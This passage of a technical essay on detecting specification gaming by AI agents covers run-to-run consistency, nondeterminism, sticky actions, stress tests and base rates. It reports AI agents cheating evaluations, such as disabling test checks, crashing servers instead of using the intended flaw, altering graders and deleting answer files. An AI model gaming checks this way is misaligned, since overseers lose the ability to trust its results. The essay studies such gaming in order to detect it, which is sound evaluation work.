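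In a second check, the task force applied the same weights to the raw data from a number of polls. The variation fell to roughly the level in the pollsters' own weighted results, even though this procedure left no opportunity for herding. It is less clear how much of the drop came from weighting by past vote. Among polls that recorded past vote, weighting by demographics alone reduced the standard deviation from 7.5 to 5.2 points, and adding the 2020 vote gave 4.1 in a slightly different set of polls. In another selection of polls, demographics alone reduced it to 4.0.

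Although the polls agreed with one another, they were still biased. Across all contests, the final polls overstated the Democratic margin by an average of 2.7 points. AAPOR warns that pollsters who use similar methods can overlook the same things, and that weighting to the 2020 vote can miss people who did not vote that year.

An evaluator could adapt both of the task force's checks. If an agent's scores are closer to those of earlier runs than later ones, it may have had access to old results, although steady improvement or a software change could also produce this pattern. If a scaffold corrects or standardizes answers before grading, the evaluator could put a reference agent's raw answers through the same processing. If the reference agent becomes just as consistent, the scaffold is enough to explain the low variance.

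## How consistent capable agents are on ordinary tasks

On ordinary tasks, consistent results usually accompany success, although a lower-tail test treats them as suspicious. Several researchers have run agents repeatedly on the same tasks and compared how similar the runs were with how often they succeeded.

### Fewer action sequences, more correct answers

Mehta gave four models 200 questions from HotpotQA, a test in which each answer combines facts from two documents. The agent could search for titles, retrieve a document, or finish with an answer. Each model attempted each question ten times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. Mehta then counted the distinct action sequences in each set of ten. A count of 1 means the agent took the same steps every time.

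Models answered correctly 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they used at most two sequences, and 41% to 65% of the time where they used four or more.

| Model | Average number of sequences | Correct, at most two sequences | Correct, four or more | Gap on easy questions (points) | Correlation after controlling for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% | −0.5 | 0.01 |
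| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 6.8 | −0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% | 16.5 | −0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% | 11.2 | −0.16 |

Easy questions alone could produce this pattern, because an agent that finds the answer at once has little reason to vary its steps and is likely to be right. Mehta estimated each question's difficulty from the four models' average accuracy on it. On the 132 easy questions, the gap shrank to between 7 and 17 points for three models and vanished for Claude, which got over 90% of them right whether or not it was consistent. On the 32 medium questions, the gap ranged from 6 to 34 points, but each group had only 6 to 22 questions.

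The last column gives the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy when difficulty is held fixed. A negative value means more sequences go with lower accuracy. For GPT-5 and Llama the correlation is −0.16, so the number of sequences explains less than 3% of the remaining variation in accuracy. The correlation is substantial only for Gemini.

This control could correct too much or too little for difficulty. A model's own results make up a quarter of each difficulty estimate, which may hide part of the effect. But a question that is easy on average can still be hard for one model, so difficulty probably still has some influence.

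### Similar tool calls

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) studied agents that call tools to send emails, schedule meetings and look up products. Six models each attempted 19 tasks ten times at temperature 1.0, producing 1,140 traces (records of the tool calls and the final response). The tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the model.

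Yagubyan's tool-sequence similarity compares the order in which an agent calls its tools. If $s_j$ is the list of tool names in run $j$, and $N$ is the number of runs, then

$$\mathrm{TSS} = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}}\sum_{j<k}\left(1-\frac{d(s_j,s_k)}{\max(|s_j|,|s_k|)}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of edits needed to turn one list into the other, counted as Rabanser and colleagues do for action sequences, and $|s_j|$ is the length of list $s_j$. Suppose one run searches the email, looks up a contact and creates an event, while another skips the contact lookup. Deleting one call from the three-call list gives the two-call list, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

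Argument consistency compares the details that the agent supplies to the tools, such as dates and search terms:

$$\mathrm{AC} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(j,k,i)\in S}\frac{|A_{j,i}\cap A_{k,i}|}{|A_{j,i}\cup A_{k,i}|}$$

The set $A_{j,i}$ contains the arguments and their values at step $i$ of run $j$, and $S$ contains every pair of runs at every step that both reach. If two calls create an event with the same date, time and length but different titles, they share three of five distinct argument-value pairs, which gives a value of 0.6.

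Average tool-sequence similarity was 0.87 and average argument consistency was 0.69, so the agents mostly repeated their procedure and varied the details. Their final texts matched exactly in fewer than 5% of comparisons.

Higher tool-sequence similarity was also associated with success. Agents completed the task correctly 90.2% of the time when similarity was at least 0.90, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. Argument consistency had no significant relationship with success.

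Part of the difference may come from the scoring. A run had to call every required tool to count as correct, so an agent that sometimes skipped one would score lower on both similarity and correctness. Yagubyan also did not control for difficulty. The reported p-values fit a sample of about 75 combinations of model and task better than the 114 in the study. The claim that these results rule out consistent failure is too strong, since about one in ten high-similarity runs was wrong.

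### Newer models and other measures

In *GraphACM*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both researchers' measures on GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. They calculated how well each measure separated tasks that an agent solved in at least five of ten runs from tasks it solved less often. The average AUROC was 0.63 for Mehta's count of sequences, 0.67 for tool-sequence similarity and 0.73 for argument consistency, which Yagubyan had found uninformative.

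The results behind these averages differ widely between benchmarks. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps by writing code, the sequence count was close to chance (0.48 to 0.53), probably because runs there average 16 to 28 steps and are almost never identical, so the count is high whether or not the agent succeeds. Tool-sequence similarity did well on AppWorld (0.75 to 0.85) but poorly on the shopping test WebShop (0.52 to 0.57). In nearly every WebShop run, the agent searches, opens a product, chooses options and buys, so failed runs resemble successful ones. On some WebShop tasks, an agent's runs were highly consistent even though it never solved the task.

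Ma and colleagues' own measure takes the share of pairs of runs that choose the same action in a given situation, then averages over situations, giving more weight to those that more runs visited. In one household task, five of ten runs began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop, so 20 of the 45 possible pairs agreed, for a value of 0.44. Later, all ten runs reached a second countertop and acted identically from then on. The weighted average had an AUROC of 0.81. Asking the agent how confident it was did almost as well, at 0.77.

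These comparisons are all between tasks. The link between consistency and ability is weaker when comparing agents. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest this is because larger models know more ways to solve a problem. In Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a table of results for 13 customer-service agents, an agent with 32.1% accuracy and one with 80.8% have the same overall consistency score, 0.76. The correlation between accuracy and consistency across the 13 agents is about 0.3, too small to distinguish from chance with so few agents.

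Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four parts: consistency, robustness (whether performance holds up under changes such as reworded instructions), predictability (whether the agent's confidence matches its results) and safety. An agent that fails every run of a task in the same way can still score very well on consistency.

### Consistently wrong answers

Mehta called a question consistently wrong if the model used at most two action sequences and its most common answer was incorrect. This happened on 5.5% of questions for Llama, 9% for GPT-5 and Gemini, and 10% for Claude. Because Claude made few errors overall, these cases accounted for 61% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 25% for Llama. A majority vote among three runs raised accuracy by at most two points, since voting cannot correct a mistake that every run makes.

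Grading errors inflate these figures. Models were consistent in 61 cases on the hard questions, and the automatic grader marked 52 of them wrong. About 30% of those 52 answers, or roughly 16, were correct, although only one person judged them. For example, the grader rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". Such errors account for about a quarter of the 67 cases on all questions in which consistent answers were marked wrong. Mehta's definition of difficulty also concentrates these errors among the hard questions, because a question looks hard if the grader rejects every model's correct answer.

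The errors had produced a misleading result. With the original grading, three of the four models did worse on hard questions when they were consistent, but with more lenient word matching, all four did 9 to 16 points better when consistent.

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) found more consistent failure in coding. Four models attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified five times each. GPT-5 submitted a patch (a proposed code change) in every run, but on 19 tasks all five patches failed the tests. Those tasks accounted for 68% of its failed runs. The share was 80% for Llama 4, 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 16% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often submitted nothing. On most tasks either all five runs passed or none did, so identical pass/fail scores across repeated runs are ordinary.

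It is less certain whether the agents kept making the same mistake. The wrong patches for a task had a textual similarity of 0.18 to 0.39, compared with 0.01 for patches from different tasks. Mehta concludes that the agent rebuilds the same wrong fix each time. But patches for one task usually edit the same code, so they should overlap even when the fixes differ. The average similarity over all tasks was 0.13 to 0.42, which suggests that wrong patches were not unusually alike, though Mehta may have calculated the two sets of figures differently.

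*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) provides clearer evidence. Models followed a path through an image and reported a sequence of eight colors. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, even though many wrong answers were possible.

Failed runs are still usually less alike than successful ones. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) compared pairs of runs on customer-service tasks. On one measure, agreement averaged 0.95 when both succeeded and 0.40 when both failed. The relationship can reverse for a weak agent. Qwen2.5-7B failed 31 of 50 airline tasks on every run and solved only one on every run, and its consistency predicted success worse than chance.

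### Systematic and random error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into bias, which recurs in every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. The division is simple for a pass/fail task. If the agent passes with probability $p$ and the target is always to pass, its average squared error is

$$1-p = (1-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Adding up each term over a benchmark gives the share of the error that is random:

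$$\frac{\sum p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum(1-p_i)}$$

In the baseline calculation, 12% (5.48/46) of the honest 100-task agent's error is random. The other 88% is systematic because half the tasks are nearly always too hard for it, so an honest agent can fail very predictably.

Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this division to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their error. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which had similar accuracy. As models got larger, their errors became more systematic on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the random share stayed the same or grew. If honest errors become more random over long tasks, unusual consistency should be a more informative sign of specification gaming on long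 tasks than on short ones.

A reliable exploit is a systematic error relative to the developer's purpose, but the flawed grader scores it as correct. Hägele and colleagues believed that the scoring in their tasks was sound, so their results do not show how exploits behave. They worry, however, that if a training objective is flawed, the resulting bias will make up most of the remaining error as more capable models make fewer other errors.

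Repeated errors on similar questions can look more systematic than they are. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of mortgage-processing agents, presents each question with two different sets of documents. Agents were 3.0 to 10.7 times as likely to err on the second version of a question if they had erred on the first. The ratio for GPT-5.5 was 6.8. The paper attributes the overwhelming majority of errors to false beliefs. But a model with no false beliefs would have a ratio of about 8 if it guessed on a tenth of the questions, got half of those wrong at random, and erred on 2% of the rest.

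Different systems also often fail in the same situations, so a shared failure does not necessarily mean that one agent copied another. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) examined cases in which 14 fast AI systems identified all the relevant facts but chose the wrong action. In 56% of these cases, at least seven systems had failed in the same situation, compared with 16% when the researchers shuffled the errors at random. GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 88% of all situations but in only 40% of the 141 that every fast system got wrong.

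### Consistency as a goal

Evaluators generally want agents to be consistent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, asks whether repeated runs of a task give the same outcome and a similar trajectory. Some developers train for it directly. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, rewarded models for having a low value of

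$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,d(a_t,a'_t)\right]$$

Here $a_t$ and $a'_t$ are the actions that two independent runs take at step $t$ from the same starting point. The disagreement $d$ is 0 if the actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relationship is unclear. $\gamma$ is the discount factor, as in the formula for the return.

The training reduced the relative variation in how quickly agents made progress in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 50.5%. An agent trained this way would look steadier than an untrained reference agent without having found any exploit. But the reward does not depend on success, so an agent that always gives the same useless response would get a perfect score. On one task, training cut average progress from 0.375 to 0.125 and also reduced its standard deviation.

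Sampling settings can change an agent's consistency without changing its ability. In a small test by Mehta, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 reduced Claude's average number of distinct action sequences from 1.7 to 1.0, while its accuracy stayed at 85%. Gemini 3 Pro at first repeated the same actions in more than 99% of runs even at temperature 0.7, because the service did not fully apply the temperature until Mehta changed a second sampling setting.

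Capable agents can also work in a similar way across tasks. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) analyzed about 9,200 coding runs by six agents. They trained a model to predict success from features such as the number of steps and the share spent editing files. They then scored how similar each agent's runs were in which features drove the prediction, with 1 meaning the same pattern every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.83 across tasks and 0.81 on repeated attempts at one task. Three Llama agents scored below 0.09 across tasks but 0.31 to 0.35 on repeated attempts. The gap between Claude and Llama disappeared when they compared the raw features, and the Llama agents shared a scaffold that may have affected their scores. Still, a similar working style across tasks is not enough to suggest an exploit.

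Mehta's results give a rough estimate of how well consistency predicts correctness. Claude used at most two action sequences on about 81% of the questions it got right and 61% of those it got wrong. Across the four models, this consistency was 1.3 to 2.3 times as common on correctly answered questions as on the others. Neither Mehta nor Yagubyan labeled runs for specification gaming, so their data cannot show whether exploits are more consistent than honest successes. Repetition alone is weak evidence, and on ordinary tasks it suggests competence.

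## Deterministic environments and tests that add randomness

Some environments have no randomness, so repeated runs can be identical whether or not the agent is gaming the specification. The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for testing agents on Atari games, originally worked this way. Every run of a game began in the same state, and a given joystick input in a given state always led to the same next state.

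In a deterministic game that always starts in the same state, an agent with a fixed policy, which always takes the same action given the same observations, plays every run identically. Its return therefore has zero variance whether the agent is skilled, mediocre or cheating. Because zero variance is certain under both gaming and honest work, the likelihood ratio (the probability of the result under gaming divided by its probability under honest work) is exactly 1, and more runs would not change it.

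### Deterministic environments and deterministic choices

Runs match exactly only if both the environment and the agent's choices are deterministic. A fixed policy can produce different runs if the starting positions change, and so can an agent that picks its actions at random, even if the game never changes.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates random choice with an imaginary customer-support agent deciding whether to look up an order, escalate the case, ask a question or deny the request. The model's scores for the four options give the lookup a probability of 64% at temperature 1 and 87% at temperature 0.5. The chance that ten runs all begin with the lookup is therefore about 1% at temperature 1 and 25% at temperature 0.5. If the agent always takes the option with the highest score, all ten will begin with the lookup.

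Even random choices are repeatable if the evaluator reuses the random-number seed and holds everything else constant. For a deployed agent, that includes the documents it retrieves, the tools available to it, the rules for retrying failed steps and the state of any live database. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a web page can change even when the seed is fixed.

### Why language models vary at temperature zero

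Setting the temperature to 0, which is meant to remove random choice, did not make benchmark scores steadier in Bjarnason and colleagues' coding tests. The standard deviation rose in four of the six combinations of model and scaffold and stayed the same in the other two. For Qwen3-32B on the minimal scaffold, it rose from 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points. Ten runs per setting are too few to establish that temperature 0 increases the variation.

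The variation begins with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can affect the answer. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding the 0.1.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, traces most of the variation in the order of addition to server load. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order in which the graphics chip adds numbers. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because the chip's parallel calculations finish at unpredictable times. When the company's researchers ran one request 1,000 times at temperature 0, they got 80 different answers. After they rewrote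 the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. *LLM-42* (2026) gives the same explanation and adds that the small differences spread through the model's layers and into later tokens.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect of batching on 32,640 next-token choices by a small Qwen model. No choice changed when they ran each input alone twice, but 62 (0.19%) changed when they ran the inputs in batches of 32. All 62 were near-ties, with less than 0.05 between the model's top two scores. If such changes were independent, an output of about 365 tokens would have an even chance of containing at least one. In a test on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of a model's answers differed somewhere depending on whether each problem was run alone or in a batch of 32.

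Some of the tested settings removed the variation by accident. With inputs of 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap between the top two scores in about 54% of choices, while batches of 32 never changed it. With inputs of 512 tokens, none of the three batch sizes changed the gap. An agent could therefore look unusually consistent because of its prompt length.

Developers can also reduce the variation through training. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained models to widen the gap between their top two scores, which reduced the share of differing answers from 53.8% to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. An evaluator who runs an agent at temperature 0 on a private machine, one request at a time, should expect identical outputs across runs whether or not the agent is honest. On a busy shared service, an honest agent's long trajectories should usually differ.

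### The Brute and sticky actions

An agent can exploit a deterministic game by memorizing a sequence of inputs that works. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested the Brute, an algorithm some of them had designed to do this. It builds a tree of the sequences it has tried and the score each one earned. Because nothing varies, one attempt shows exactly what a sequence will score. The Brute then follows the best sequence it has found, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better sequence. It uses the screen only to keep track of its place in the tree.

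This is specification gaming because the benchmark was meant to measure general competence. In an earlier evaluation that Machado and colleagues cite, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Their remedy was "sticky actions". At each step, the game ignores the agent's new action with probability $\varsigma$ and repeats the previous one:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

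Here $a$ is the action the agent chose and $A_t$ is the action the game carries out. Machado and colleagues set $\varsigma$ to 0.25. If the agent keeps choosing the same new action, the chance that this action starts exactly $k$ steps late is $\varsigma^k(1-\varsigma)$, so 75% of new actions start on time and 19% start one step late. The average delay is a third of a step, and an agent that watches the screen can adjust to it. But a memorized sequence with 20 changes of action has a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of running exactly as planned.

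Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two ordinary learning methods. DQN trains a neural network on images of the screen, while Sarsa(λ) learns from visual features that researchers designed by hand. The table gives average scores without and with sticky actions:

| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
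| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

On Asterix, the Brute kept 4% of its score and DQN kept 89%. In each of the five games, the Brute kept at most 38%, while the other two methods kept at least 80%.

The spread of the scores would not have exposed the Brute. In the deterministic version of Asterix, the standard deviation between training trials was 15% of the mean for the Brute, 12% for DQN and 21% for Sarsa(λ). With sticky actions, the Brute's standard deviation fell from 1,018 points to 31, so an evaluator looking only for low variance would have had more reason to suspect the Brute after its exploit stopped working. The change in the Brute's average score was much more informative, at 6.5 times its original standard deviation, compared with 0.9 times for DQN.

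### Choosing what to disturb

Machado and colleagues retrained each method with sticky actions, so their results show what the methods could learn in a noisy game. An evaluator usually has a finished agent and wants to know how it responds to new noise. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) tested this with two finished agents. The first had evolved in fully deterministic games and tended to memorize action sequences. The second had evolved in the same games with 0.5% of its actions chosen at random, and it scored lower but tolerated noise better. An ideal disturbance would lower the first agent's scores without affecting the second's.

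They tried three disturbances on 61 games:

- Random waiting. The agent had to do nothing for up to 499 steps before it could play. This changed the memorizing agent's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. But it also badly hurt the noise-trained agent.
- Random actions. Replacing even 0.5% of actions with random ones drastically reduced the memorizing agent's scores. Earlier researchers had used 5%.
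- Repeated actions. Repeating the last action at random hurt the memorizing agent about as much as random actions did, but had very little effect on the noise-trained agent.

Hausknecht and Stone therefore preferred repeated actions. The comparison may slightly favor repeated actions, because the noise-trained agent had practiced recovering from unwanted actions but not handling unfamiliar starts.

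Machado and colleagues also object that random starts leave the game deterministic once play begins. Methods like the Brute still do well, and an agent can still trigger a bug that requires perfect timing. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used only random starts, and most of their Q\*bert results had zero variance. Random actions, by contrast, hurt honest agents too, because one wrong jump in Q\*bert can send the player off the pyramid. With sticky actions, an agent that notices danger can usually escape by sending a different command.

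Anyone interpreting Atari results still needs to check the software version. According to Farama Foundation's *Environments*, the documentation for the current software, version 5 environments repeat actions with probability 0.25 by default, while version 4 environments never do. Zero variance from a fixed policy is therefore normal in version 4 but would need an explanation in version 5.

Sticky actions are one example of a perturbation test, in which the evaluator changes something and measures the effect on the score. A difficult disturbance will lower any agent's score, so the evaluator should also test an honest reference agent and measure how much more the suspect agent's score falls than the reference agent's.

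Determinism makes passive variance useless but makes a perturbation test easier to interpret. Hydari and Iqbal recommend using recorded tool outputs and saved copies of the agent's context to reproduce a run. An evaluator could also use these recordings to change one thing at a time. For example, if an agent summarizes a spreadsheet, the evaluator could change one large total and rerun the agent. An honest summary should report the new total, while a made-up one may not. If nothing else varies, one pair of runs is enough to show that the change made a difference.

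The evaluator should compare the final summaries rather than the trajectories, because even an edit that is irrelevant to the task could change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen and lead the agent to take different steps. A harmless change, such as renaming the spreadsheet, would show how much the agent's behavior changes for this reason alone.

### Exploits that survive noise

Sticky actions work against the Brute because its exploit requires exact timing, but an exploit that bypasses the task may not need it. The evolved program that deleted the files of correct answers would have received a perfect score with any amount of noise in its inputs, as long as it eventually deleted them. An agent that alters its grader could likewise keep its high score despite almost any disturbance to the task. Hausknecht and Stone mention a simpler case, a policy that always takes the same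 action and so is unaffected when actions are repeated.

Noise can even lower an honest program's score more than an exploiting program's. Sticky actions would waste some of the steps that Osei's honest cleaning program needed to reach the bin, so that program would probably lose more points than the rug program. An evaluator who treated every large drop as a sign of gaming would then flag the honest program.

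The evaluator therefore has to decide in advance how each change should affect honest work. For example, small delays should barely affect a skilled Atari player, while a heavier aircraft should lower the score in Feldt's braking simulator. The evaluator can instead vary the grading, for example by switching judges, as Zheng and colleagues did with their null model.

### The Evaluator Stress Test

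*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) proposes a more systematic way to find out what a score depends on. Its Evaluator Stress Test uses controlled changes to separate gains due to exploitable features, such as formatting or a bug in simulated physics, from gains due to better content.

The logic comes down to two differences. Let $s(f,c)$ be the score of an output with exploitable features $f$ and content $c$. The evaluator changes each in turn while holding the other constant:

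$$\Delta_f = s(f,c)-s(f',c) \qquad \Delta_c = s(f,c)-s(f,c')$$

If $c'$ is worse content, a sound grader should give a large $\Delta_c$ and a small $\Delta_f$. The opposite pattern means the score depends on something other than the quality of the content.

That pattern does not necessarily mean the agent is gaming. In the data-entry setting, replacing a made-up summary with random words in the same format would not change the score, so $\Delta_c$ would be zero. But $\Delta_c$ would also be zero for an honest summary, because the check ignores the content of both. The two differences show that the grader is flawed, but the evaluator needs other evidence to decide whether the agent took advantage of the flaw.

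Improvements in score are easier to interpret. Suppose a new version of an agent scores ten points higher than the old one, but only one point higher when the evaluator removes the formatting from both versions' answers. Formatting then accounts for nine of the ten points. This comparison works only if the answers mean the same without their formatting and the evaluator knows which features are exploitable. The researchers who found the Q\*bert bug did not know what caused it, so they could not have removed it to see how the score changed.

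The published figures for reinforcement learning are weak evidence for the Stress Test. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Shihab and colleagues report a precision of 78.4% (the share of flagged runs that were gaming) and a recall of 81.7% (the share of gaming runs that were flagged). The same figures appeared in the first version, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, in July 2025. That version did not include the Stress Test and instead evaluated six detectors that monitored agents without disturbing anything. The figures therefore describe the older detectors, unless the two methods happened to match to a tenth of a percentage point on both measures.

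The older results also have problems. The detector for specification gaming needs a reliable, separate measure of the true objective to compare with the agent's reward, and evaluators often lack one. Shihab and colleagues also designed three of their 15 environments to provoke gaming, which may have made it easier to detect. They calculated precision and recall from 2,156 runs that experts had labeled, but elsewhere they describe all 2,156 as free of gaming, in which case every alarm would have been false.

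One of the six detectors examines sequences of actions. It learns which actions normally follow each pair of actions, then calculates each run's perplexity, a measure of how surprising its actions are. It raises an alarm only when perplexity is more than two standard deviations above normal. The paper lists repetitive behavior as a sign of specification gaming, such as a boat circling to collect checkpoints. The detector could catch the boat if circling is rare in normal runs. But an agent that repeats a common sequence of actions would have unusually low perplexity, so the detector would miss it. An alarm for low perplexity would catch that agent, but it would also flag honest agents that repeat an efficient routine.

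## Base rates and what an alarm is worth

Every test for low variation sometimes raises an alarm about an honest agent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is correct depends on how often that happens, how often the test catches agents that are gaming, and how common gaming is.

### From an alarm to a probability

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. If 2% of agents are gaming, there are 2 gaming agents for every 98 honest ones, so the odds of gaming are 2/98, or about 0.02. An alarm multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio:

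$$\frac{P(G)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(\text{alarm} \mid G)}{P(\text{alarm} \mid H)} = \frac{P(G \mid \text{alarm})}{P(H \mid \text{alarm})}$$

Here $G$ means that the agent is gaming and $H$ that it is honest. The first fraction is the prior odds, and the result is the posterior odds. In the likelihood ratio, the numerator is the test's sensitivity (the share of gaming agents it flags) and the denominator is its false-alarm rate. Odds of $o$ correspond to a probability of $o/(1+o)$.

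Suppose the test has a sensitivity of 23%, the share of invented data sets (9 of 39) that the best variance tests flagged in the fabrication study. The figure is only an illustration, because that study did not test agents. With a base rate of 2%, the value of an alarm depends on the false-alarm rate as follows:

| False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of gaming after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
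| 1% | 23 | 32% |
| 8% | 2.9 | about 6% |
| 60% | 0.38 | 0.8% |

The first row assumes that a test set to the 1% level flags 1% of honest agents. The second uses the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate in the fabrication study. The chance that a flagged agent is gaming is one in three under the first assumption and one in eighteen under the second.

The 60% in the last row is the false-alarm rate of the badly built baseline that treated easy and hard tasks alike. With that baseline, an alarm lowers the probability of gaming, because honest agents set it off more often than gaming agents do. In practice, a baseline that is too wide would also flag more of the gaming agents, but even if it flagged all of them, an alarm would raise the probability of gaming only from 2% to 3.3%.

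A p-value of 0.01 means that an honest agent's scores would be at least this regular 1% of the time. This is easy to mistake for the probability that the agent is honest, which also depends on what share of all agents are honest. In the first row, every agent that sets off the alarm has a p-value of 0.01 or less, yet 68% of them are honest.

The lack of an alarm from such a test is also weak evidence that an agent is not gaming. It lowers the probability of gaming only from 2% to 1.6%, because the test misses 77% of gaming agents.

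### Screening many agents

An evaluator who screens 1,000 agent-task pairs (one agent's repeated runs of one task) at the same 2% base rate has 20 cases of gaming and 980 honest ones. At the 1% level, the test raises about 5 true alarms and 10 false ones, and misses the other 15 cases of gaming. Collecting fresh runs for the 15 flagged pairs would clear nearly all the honest ones if chance caused the false alarms, but not if a bad baseline did, because the same honest agents would set off the alarm again.

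With 980 honest pairs, at least one false alarm is almost certain. The Bonferroni correction limits this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% across 1,000 tests, a test should raise an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.00005. This limit holds even if the tests are related.

Correcting the threshold makes the test much less sensitive. When an exploit cuts the variance to a quarter of a correct baseline's, ten runs give a 50% chance of detecting it at the 1% level but only about a 1% chance at the corrected level. With twenty runs, the chance falls from 95% to about 25%. A baseline built from 10,000 simulations also cannot produce a p-value smaller than about 0.0001, so no agent tested against it could reach the corrected threshold.

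The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, which is closer to what an evaluator wants to know. To limit that share to 10% in 1,000 tests, the evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.0001, the second with 0.0002, and so on. The evaluator then flags every pair up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit. Both procedures rely on correct p-values, so neither can correct the errors caused by a baseline that is too wide.

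Choosing the test after looking at the data causes the same problem and is harder to notice. Suppose an evaluator checks an agent's scores, step counts, running times and seven other measures, then reports only the most suspicious result. If the ten measures are independent, an honest agent has a 9.6% chance of falling below the 1% threshold on at least one of them. Even if this search caught every gaming agent, the likelihood ratio would be only about 10, and an alarm would raise the probability of gaming from 2% to 18%.

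The evaluator can avoid this by writing down the test before collecting the runs. If the right test isn't obvious in advance, they can reasonably explore one batch of runs to choose a test, then apply it once to a new batch.

### How common gaming is

The 2% base rate was an assumption, and measured rates differ from it in both directions. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched the center's past evaluation records for cheating, counting solutions that exploited a gap between what a task was meant to measure and how the evaluators had built it. On SWE-bench Verified, models succeeded by disabling checks in the tests in at least 0.2% of records and by looking up newer versions of the code in at least 0.1%. On an internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known security flaws, models crashed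 the server instead of using the intended flaw in at least 4.8%.

Rates in 2026 were often much higher. *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, by the AI evaluation research organization METR, found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks requiring eight hours or more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

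The difference between models can be larger than the difference between benchmarks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI safety company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the tracker's figures for other models, including 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are imprecise. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

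If the likelihood ratio stays at 23, the same alarm means very different things at these base rates:

| Where the base rate comes from | Base rate | Probability of gaming after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled checks on SWE-bench Verified | 0.2% | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on ordinary tasks | 0.8% | 16% |
| Crashed servers on CVE-Bench | 4.8% | 54% |
| Successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more | 16% | 81% |
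| Gemini 3.8 Flash on ordinary tasks | 62.8% | 97% |

These rates are per run, but an evaluator applies a consistency test to a set of runs, so the rates are only a rough guide to the base rate the evaluator needs. For example, ten cheating runs could come from one agent that always cheats on a task or from ten agents that each cheated once.

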